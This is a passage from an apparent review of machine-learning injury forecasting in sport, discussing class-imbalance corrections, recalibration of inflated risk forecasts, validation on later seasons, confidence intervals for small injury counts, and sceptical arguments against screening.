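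Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes (2026), in *When Minute-Resolution Monitoring Meets Session-Level Injury Labels*, ran a larger set of comparisons on Norwegian women's football. Their models used the first 10 to 60 minutes of a session to identify sessions on days with an injury report. They compared training with synthetic data from SMOTE or CTGAN (a neural network that generates artificial records) to training without synthetic data. Two types of model, six time points, two methods and three amounts of synthetic data made 72 comparisons. They added synthetic cases only to the training data, and no athlete was in both the training and test sets.

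With 30 minutes of data, SMOTE raised the random forest's AUROC by 0.02 to 0.04 from a baseline of 0.627. With 40 minutes, CTGAN raised it by nearly 0.05 at two of the three amounts of synthetic data. Logistic regression gained little from either method, and CTGAN often made it worse. Both models seem to have used class weights already, so the comparisons measure the effect of adding synthetic cases to a weighted model rather than an uncorrected one.

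These gains are weak evidence, because all 22 injury-associated sessions came from five athletes. When Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes gave each athlete equal weight, the effect reversed direction in about a quarter of the comparisons. They call the comparisons exploratory and did not correct for multiple testing. An audit of CTGAN found no copies of real cases, but its synthetic injuries differed from the real ones by more than half a standard deviation on 49 of 63 inputs.

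Medicine has larger datasets. In *A Systematic Evaluation of Imbalance Handling Methods in Biomedical Binary Classification*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) tested the usual methods for handling imbalance on tables, text and X-rays. They chose each model's threshold on separate validation data and left the test data unaltered. Their dataset closest to injury data is a table of intensive-care patients, 6.6% of whom died.

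| Training data | Logistic regression, AUPRC | Random forest, AUPRC | Random forest, F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 0.739 | 0.822 | 0.755 |
| Undersampling | 0.511 | 0.794 | 0.741 |
| Random oversampling | 0.664 | 0.821 | 0.764 |
| SMOTE | 0.620 | 0.734 | 0.650 |
| Class weights | 0.644 | 0.824 | 0.770 |

Every rebalancing method made logistic regression worse. Oversampling and class weights slightly improved the random forest's F1 but hardly changed its AUPRC, so the gain came from which cases it flagged at one threshold, not from a better overall ranking. Chen and colleagues found larger F1 gains with a language model on text. They recommend oversampling or class weights for powerful models and advise against undersampling and SMOTE. Few clubs have enough injuries to train the kind of model that benefited most.

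In *Tipping the Balance*, Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026) retrained models on ten clinical datasets with 605,842 patients in total, changing only the class mix of the training data. Balancing the classes changed AUROC by −0.002 with oversampling, −0.004 with undersampling and −0.01 with SMOTE, and no method gave a systematic improvement. The events made up 1.85% to 35% of cases, so most were more common than injuries, but the results agree with those of Carey and colleagues. Together, the two studies give a club little reason to expect better forecasts from resampling.

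### Inflated probabilities and how to repair them

Half of all player-sessions in balanced training data lead to an injury, so a model trained on that data gives forecasts that are too high. For the invented squad, balancing multiplies the odds of injury by 99. A player with an alarm, whose real risk is 9.2%, would get a forecast of 91%, and a player without one, whose real risk is about 0.5%, would get 34%.

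The simulations by van den Goorbergh and colleagues closely match this arithmetic. The calibration intercept is in log odds, so it should fall by about the logarithm of the multiplier.

| Events in the original data | Odds multiplier after balancing | Expected intercept | Median intercepts in the simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | −0.85 | −0.7 or lower |
| 10% | 9 | −2.2 | −2.1 or lower |
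| 1% | 99 | −4.6 | −4.5 or lower |

Models trained on unaltered data had median intercepts close to zero. AUROC was no better after balancing, and undersampling often lowered it.

Balancing also makes the injury rate determine how much worse a missed injury is assumed to be than a needless change to a session. At a prevalence of 1%, a 50% threshold on the balanced model corresponds to a 1% threshold on the original probabilities, which is the right choice only if a missed injury is as bad as 99 needless changes. At a prevalence of 0.3%, the implied ratio is about 330.

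Van den Goorbergh and colleagues found that, in real data on ovarian tumours, the inflated forecasts would lead to too many referrals for specialist surgery. At referral thresholds of 30% or more, the models trained on balanced data had a negative net benefit, so doctors would have done better to refer nobody than to use them.

The simplest fix is to divide the forecast odds by 99, using Elkan's correction for a changed base rate. This suits random undersampling, which changes only the injury rate. Another option is to refit only the model's intercept on data with the original injury rate. In the simulations, this brought the median intercepts back to between −0.07 and 0.03.

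Neither repair corrects the spread of the forecasts. The forecasts were also too extreme after SMOTE and, to a lesser extent, after random oversampling, with calibration slopes below 1. Carriero, Luijken and colleagues (2025), in *The Harms of Class Imbalance Corrections for Machine Learning Based Prediction Models*, extended the simulations to machine learning methods and found that recalibration could not always correct the overestimated risks.

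*External validation of machine learning models for predicting prehospital delay* reports how stroke-care models performed at a second hospital. A logistic regression trained with SMOTE had a Brier score of 0.180. Recalibration improved this to 0.123 but required outcomes from the second hospital. The same type of model trained without SMOTE scored 0.122 without recalibration.

Recalibrating the intercept does not change the ranking of player-sessions. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues point out that rebalancing and then recalibrating is therefore worth the effort only if rebalancing improved that ranking. A club that only wants more alarms can train on its unaltered data and lower the threshold.

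## How well have forecasters done on later data?

Few researchers have tested an injury forecaster on data from a later period, and most who have report weak results. Their models rank player-sessions only a little better than chance, and most of their alarms are false. The strongest results come from tests on so few injuries that luck could explain much of the success.

### Ranking player-sessions in a later season

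Carey and colleagues trained their models on 9,203 player-sessions from the Australian club's 2014 and 2015 seasons and tested them on 4,664 from 2016. The inputs were five measures of load, summaries of those measures, the player's age and the type of session. For non-contact injuries, no model reached an average AUROC of 0.65, whether the researchers counted all such injuries or only those that caused absence. Models that used a single load measure did worse. Hamstring injuries seemed easier to forecast. A logistic regression averaged 0.72 on unprocessed data, and the best result was 0.76, on data prepared differently.

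In their Irish rugby study, Leckey and colleagues tested models on nine months of data, starting three weeks before the season's first competitive match. Their best model, CatBoost, combines many small decision trees. It had an AUROC of 0.66 but an AUPRC of only 0.008, about twice the prevalence of 0.0039.

| Test | Injuries | Prevalence | AUROC | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey and colleagues, non-contact | 67 | 1.4% | below 0.65 | 0.07 either way |
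| Carey and colleagues, hamstring | 13 | 0.3% | 0.72 | 0.56 to 0.88 |
| Leckey and colleagues | 54 | 0.39% | 0.66 | 0.58 to 0.74 |

The intervals come from a standard formula that treats the injuries as independent. There are so many injury-free player-sessions that the width of an interval depends almost entirely on the number of injuries. The margin is roughly 0.6 divided by the square root of the number of injuries, so halving it takes four times as many injuries.

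The hamstring result is imprecise, and it is probably also too high because it is the best of many combinations of model, injury definition and data preparation. Carey and colleagues ran their whole procedure 50 times, but they tested every run on the same 13 injuries, so the spread of the results shows only the effect of random choices in tuning and sampling.

Some of the rugby model's score may come from the fixture list. Its most influential input was whether the next session was a match or training. Players had 12.6 injuries per 1,000 hours in matches and 2.4 in training, and matches made up about 11% of exposures. If matches and training sessions lasted equally long on average, about 39% of injuries would happen in matches. A rule that scored every match above every training session would then have an AUROC of

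(1 + 0.39 − 0.11) / 2 = 0.64

This rough estimate would fall to about 0.61 if match appearances were somewhat shorter than training sessions. Even so, it suggests that a model with GPS data, wellness scores and strength tests did little better than one using only the calendar. The Australian models also knew the type of session, so the same doubt applies to them.

### Alarms in a later season

The rugby model raised 626 alarms in the test period, and eight were right. Its precision of 1.3% was about three times the prevalence of injury. The injuries it caught accounted for 15% of the days lost, the same as their share of all injuries, so it was no better at finding serious injuries than minor ones.

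None of the other four models struck a better balance between detecting injuries and avoiding false alarms. The logistic regression detected 22 of the 54 injuries, but its precision of 0.5% implies that it raised more than 4,000 alarms, equal to about a third of all player-sessions. The support vector machine detected one injury.

Figures were much higher in a study of a Premier League club. *A multi-season machine learning approach* (Majumdar, Bakirov and colleagues, 2024) trained models on four and a half seasons and tested them on the next half-season. The data covered 35 players and 106 inputs. The best model, a neural network, had a recall of 77% and a precision of 13%.

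Most of the difference in precision comes from the label, which covers seven days and so turned 133 injuries into 378 positive rows. The 37 "injuries" in the test data are also positive rows, and at the same ratio they would represent about 13 separate injuries.

The longer label also raised prevalence in the test data to 7.0%. The network flagged 221 of the 530 rows (42%), and 28 of those alarms were correct. Positive rows were therefore 1.8 times as common among flagged rows as among all rows. The rugby model achieved a higher ratio, but it flagged only 4.5% of player-sessions, which makes a high ratio easier to achieve.

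The scores also leave out the last two months of the half-season, which had no positive rows, so about 100 injury-free rows seem to be missing. If the network had flagged these at the same rate as the other injury-free rows, its precision would have been about 11%.

A bigger concern is that the test half-season, though later than the training data, influenced the model. Majumdar and colleagues write that they kept the test data out of training and validation, but they also describe choosing the extra weight for injury cases by running the models repeatedly and looking at how they performed on the test data.

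Their results still show why testing by date matters:

| Neural network | Cross-validation | Later half-season |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Recall | 86% | 76% |
| False positive rate | 26% | 39% |
| Precision | 10% | 13% |

The 76% is 28 of 37; the published 77% appears to be the average of three monthly figures. The model became worse at both catching injuries and avoiding false alarms, but its precision rose because prevalence had doubled. The average of recall and specificity fell from 0.80 to about 0.68, a much larger drop than the few hundredths of AUROC that next-session forecasts typically lose. Leakage from combining random folds with a seven-day label could explain some of the drop.

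The players' data had also changed. A running average of estimated energy use, one of the network's three most important inputs, was above 6.14 in 334 of the 378 positive rows but in none of the 530 test rows. The club may have changed its training or its measurements. Majumdar and colleagues point out that a simple 90/10 split of the whole dataset would have made this input look more important than it was.

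They also tried to reproduce Rossi and colleagues' method on their own data. Feature selection kept only one input, and the forecasts were worse than those from the Italian club. They report no figures, so this is only a hint that the Italian results may not transfer.

### Tests that may not use later data

Researchers often describe their test data as "unseen" or "held out" without giving dates. *Forecasting football injuries by combining screening, monitoring and machine learning* (2023) covers 88 players from four men's professional teams, who had 51 non-contact injuries that caused absence. Combining pre-season tests with regular monitoring gave an AUROC of 0.61 in cross-validation and 0.62 on a holdout set.

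The agreement between the two scores can't yet count as evidence about later seasons, because the abstract does not state that the holdout set came from a later period. The holdout set must also have been small. If it contained a fifth of the injuries, the margin of error would be almost 0.2 either way. The researchers report that accuracy varied with how they split the data, attribute this to the low number of injuries, and call for outside testing on new data.

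General reviews are more favourable because they combine different kinds of test. *Machine learning methods in sport injury prediction and prevention* (Van Eetvelde, Mendonça and colleagues, 2021) reports AUROCs from 0.52 to 0.87 across 11 studies and concludes that current methods can identify athletes at high risk. Seven of those studies used cross-validation. Seven also had one row per athlete, so they predicted who would get injured over a long period rather than in the next session. *Machine learning applications in sport* (Cattle, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) repeats the range as a sign of moderate accuracy, but rates the quality of injury-prediction research as low overall.

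### How little one season can settle

A recall of 64% sounds precise, but in the Italian replay it meant 9 of 14 injuries. The Wilson interval shows which true rates are reasonably consistent with such a result. For x successes in n cases, with p = x/n and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The Wilson interval never goes below 0% or above 100%, unlike the simpler "plus or minus two standard errors", and it works reasonably well when n is small. For 9 of 14, it gives 0.612 ± 0.224, or 39% to 84%.

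| Test | Injuries caught | 95% interval | Correct alarms | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rossi and colleagues, replay | 9 of 14 | 39% to 84% | 9 of 16 | 33% to 77% |
| Huth and colleagues, replay | 5 of 22 | 10% to 43% | 5 of about 92 | 2% to 12% |
| Leckey and colleagues | 8 of 54 | 8% to 27% | 8 of 626 | 0.65% to 2.5% |

A forecaster that catches only 45% of injuries in the long run would catch at least nine of 14 in about one season in eight. A club that bought the Italian forecaster expecting it to catch two-thirds of injuries could easily find that it catches fewer, even if nothing about the club changed.

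The rugby model's precision was above the prevalence of 0.39%, so its alarms probably contained some information. Chance and the difference in prevalence can't fully explain the gap between the Italian and Irish results. Even the lower limit of the interval for the Italian precision, 33%, would convert to about 7% at the Irish prevalence, well above the Irish upper limit of 2.5%. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the sport, the data or the method, possibly including the future information that seems to have entered the Italian replay.

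Repeating a test on the same data does not narrow these intervals. In random cross-validation, the precision of Rossi and colleagues' decision tree had a standard deviation of 0.11 over 10,000 repetitions. Dividing by the square root of 10,000 gives a standard error of 0.001, but this measures only the uncertainty in the average over all possible splits of the same 23 injuries. If the tree caught 18 of those 23, the interval for its recall would still be 58% to 90%, however often the researchers reshuffled the data.

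Majumdar and colleagues' neural network had a recall of 86% over 1,000 runs of cross-validation, with a spread of four percentage points. Its recall was ten points lower in the later half-season. Their other main model, XGBoost, caught 13 of 14 positive rows in the first test month and 5 of 14 in the second.

### Injuries clustered in a few players

The Wilson interval treats each injury as an independent trial, but several injuries to the same player are not independent. If a model gives a player high scores all season because of past injuries, it will tend to catch most of that player's new injuries, and if it gives the player low scores, it will tend to miss them all. The eight injuries that the rugby model caught were to six players, two of whom had two each. The 23 Italian injuries were to 13 players.

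A common approximation divides the number of injuries by

1 + (m − 1)r

where m is the average number of injuries per injured player, and r is the correlation between a model's success on one injury and its success on another to the same player. If r is 0, every injury counts fully. If r is 1, only the number of injured players matters.

The Norwegian women's football study by Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes is an extreme case. Its 22 injury-associated sessions came from five of the 27 athletes in the analysis, an average of 4.4 each (m = 4.4). If r were 0.5, those 22 sessions would carry only about as much information as eight independent ones.

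Nobody knows r in advance, so they resampled by athlete, a method known as a cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw 27 athletes at random from the 27, with replacement. Some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every session of each athlete drawn, along with the forecasts already made for those sessions.
3. Calculate the AUROC for this artificial squad, unless it contains no injuries.
4. Repeat 1,000 times and take the range that holds the middle 95% of the results.

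Each of the five injured athletes is missing, along with all her injuries, from about 36% of the artificial squads. The number of injured athletes also varies, from two to eight in about nine squads out of ten. The interval therefore reflects how much the result depends on a few people. Drawing individual sessions instead would almost always include some injuries from each of the five athletes, so the interval would usually be too narrow.

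The AUROC also depends on how sessions are weighted. An ordinary AUROC gives more influence to athletes with more sessions. When Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes gave each athlete equal weight, the AUROC of their logistic regression after 20 minutes of a session rose from 0.557 to 0.746. They stress that this does not make the model better, because the two figures measure different things. Still, a reader could call the same forecasts nearly useless or fairly good, depending on which measure the researchers chose.

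Even resampling by athlete leaves out some of the uncertainty from training the model, and five injured athletes can't represent the variety of athletes the forecaster will be used on. The test also used different athletes from the same season, not a later one. A second team's 1,484 sessions couldn't provide a separate check because they had no matching injury reports.

Self-reports may have missed some injuries on that team. Medical records used in *Time-to-Injury Forecasting in Elite Female Football* list 43 injuries over two seasons for what appears to be the same team. However, more of those injuries occurred in the second season, which Chatzidimitriou and Tserpes did not study.

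### The sceptics' case

Bahr argues that pre-season screening tests of qualities such as strength, balance and landing technique do not work for predicting injury and "probably never will". Results on these tests form a continuous range, so he expects injured and uninjured athletes to overlap on most of them, as they did on the jump-landing test. A link between a test result and injury can be statistically significant, and help explain why injuries happen, without identifying who will get hurt.

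One of his examples is a study of 614 footballers, 190 of whom later strained a hamstring. Weaker hamstrings were associated with injury, but the strength test had an AUROC of only 0.56. Cut-offs also fail to transfer from one group of athletes to another. Three studies of another hamstring strength test, each in a different group, found best cut-offs of 256, 268 and 337 newtons.

Bahr would require three steps before anyone used a test to choose athletes for preventive treatment:

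1. Researchers show a strong relationship between the test result and later injuries.
2. They set a cut-off in advance and show that it works in new groups of athletes.
3. They run a randomised trial showing that treating only the flagged athletes is better than treating everyone.

In 2016 he knew of no test that had adequate results at the second step, and no trial that supported screening at the third.

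The third step is difficult because some prevention is practical to give to the whole team. In a trial that Bahr describes, a hamstring exercise programme cut injuries by 86% among players with a previous hamstring injury and by 59% among the others. If those reductions had applied to the 19 new strains in the Icelandic study, giving the exercises to everyone would have prevented about 14 strains, compared with about nine if only previously injured players had received them.

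*There are many good reasons to screen your athletes* (Van Dyk, Bakken and colleagues, including Bahr, 2017) still supports screening for other purposes. For example, an examination can find existing health problems that need treatment and give medical staff a record of how a player performs when healthy.

The argument about overlap also applies to daily forecasters. In the rugby test, injuries occurred across the whole range of scores, and 26 of the 54 followed scores below 0.5. Leckey and colleagues suggest that the methods they tried may not be able, in practice, to forecast rare, properly defined injuries.

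The argument for treating everyone applies less well when staff respond to an alarm with rest rather than an exercise programme, because a club can't rest its whole squad before a match. A fairer trial of a daily forecaster would compare it with medical staff assigning the same number of rest days on their judgement alone. The randomised athletics trial planned by Iatropoulos and colleagues would not satisfy Bahr's third step either, because its control group gets no prevention programme.

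### Narrower injury types and more data

Together, the studies by Carey and colleagues and by Ruddy and colleagues don't show that hamstring injuries are easier to forecast. Defenders of forecasting argue that researchers have been combining injuries with different causes, and Carey and colleagues recommend concentrating on specific types. Their hamstring result is the main evidence for this from a later season. The hamstring models of Ruddy and colleagues had a median AUROC of only 0.52 when tested on a different year. With 26 or 27 injured players in each year, the margin of error is about 0.12 either way, so the interval overlaps the one for Carey and colleagues' result, and the two studies don't contradict each other.

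Jauhiainen and colleagues narrowed the target further, to tears of one knee ligament without a direct blow to the leg. Even with 283 measurements per player, their average AUROC in cross-validation was 0.63, and they concluded that these variables could not predict the injury in practice. Because the players joined the study over several years, the researchers could also have trained on the earlier intakes and tested on the later ones.

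A narrower definition leaves fewer injuries to learn from, so a second option is to collect more data. Carey and colleagues tested whether this would help by plotting learning curves, which show how a model's score changes as its training data grow. The two curves they published support different conclusions.

The support vector machine had overfitted its training data. Increasing those data from 460 to 9,203 player-sessions improved its test score by only about 5%, and the researchers estimated that the model might need at least ten times more data. They suggest that a practically useful model could need well over ten seasons of data. For the hamstring model, training and test scores met at an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.8, so more data of the same kind would probably help little. To improve, that model would need better inputs or a more flexible form.

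A club that can't wait ten seasons for more data can pool its records with other clubs. The Irish rugby study is the clearest test of pooling on later data. Its four provincial teams used the same GPS equipment and injury database, which gave the models 207 injuries to train on, but the AUROC was still 0.66. Pooling on this scale has not solved the problem, although the increase in data was far smaller than the tenfold increase that Carey and colleagues had in mind.

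### Longer windows and time-to-injury models

If the exact day is too hard to forecast, a model could forecast injury over a longer window. Carey and colleagues tested five-day labels, which brought their models' AUROCs close to 0.5. *Time-to-Injury Forecasting in Elite Female Football* tried windows of 3, 5, 7, 10 and 14 days with three standard models, but abandoned the idea because performance dropped sharply.

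*SoccerGuard* (2024), which describes a system for investigating injury risk in football, reports the opposite result. Its best scores came with longer forecasting windows, shorter input windows and a balanced dataset. This does not refute the other two studies, because longer forecasting windows and balanced data can both raise precision and F1 by making injuries more common in the data. A fair comparison of windows needs a measure such as AUROC, calculated on a later period with the real injury rate.

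Time-to-injury models estimate how risk changes over the coming days, so no single window has to be chosen. They can also use data from players who had not been injured when the data ended. *Time-to-Injury Forecasting in Elite Female Football* used DeepHit, a neural network designed to predict when events will happen, to forecast the next seven days from 21 days of data.

Its C-index of 0.762 on the last fifth of the data depended on how the researchers filled in missing values. About 15 of the 37 players had no data for roughly half of their training days. The C-index was 0.660 when the researchers drew a straight line between known values, and 0.762 when they estimated each missing value from how the player usually compared with her teammates. They seem to have picked the second method because it gave the better test result, so 0.762 is probably optimistic.

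They conclude that DeepHit outperformed the standard models, but the scores aren't comparable. XGBoost's AUROC of 0.876 for next-day injuries is higher than DeepHit's C-index, but the two models were scored on different tasks. The next-day test also seems to have included very few injuries. A random forest had a precision of 100% and a recall of 36.4%, which is consistent with catching four of 11 injuries with no false alarms. With only four alarms, the 95% interval for precision runs from 51% to 100%.

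The researchers list replaying the data in date order, adding new data gradually, as future work. Huth and colleagues had already replayed a season with a different kind of time-to-injury model. Neither study compared time-to-injury models with ordinary classification on the same later injuries using the same score, so neither shows that time-to-injury models forecast better.

### Risk information without alarms

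Leckey and colleagues suggest that researchers may need to move beyond yes-or-no predictions, for example by telling players their individual risk. Based on their test results, a player might be told that the injury rate is about 0.75% after a score of 0.5 or more, compared with 0.26% after a lower score. The higher scores made up 27% of the test forecasts and preceded 28 of the 54 injuries.

A threefold difference could be useful if staff can respond with something simple, perhaps a longer warm-up. But the scores are far too high to read as probabilities, partly because the researchers gave injury cases extra weight when training the model. A player with a score of 0.5 or more had less than a 1% chance of injury in the next session. The researchers did not assess calibration, which a club would need to correct before showing the scores to players.

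The French athletics study by Dandrieux and colleagues is the closest to a live test of this approach, but it could not establish whether seeing the daily risk estimates prevented injuries.

A displayed risk must also add to what staff already know, such as which players have been injured before and that matches are more dangerous than training. Researchers could test whether a model predicts a later season's injuries better than a simple table of injury rates by session type and injury history, which any club with a few years of records can produce.
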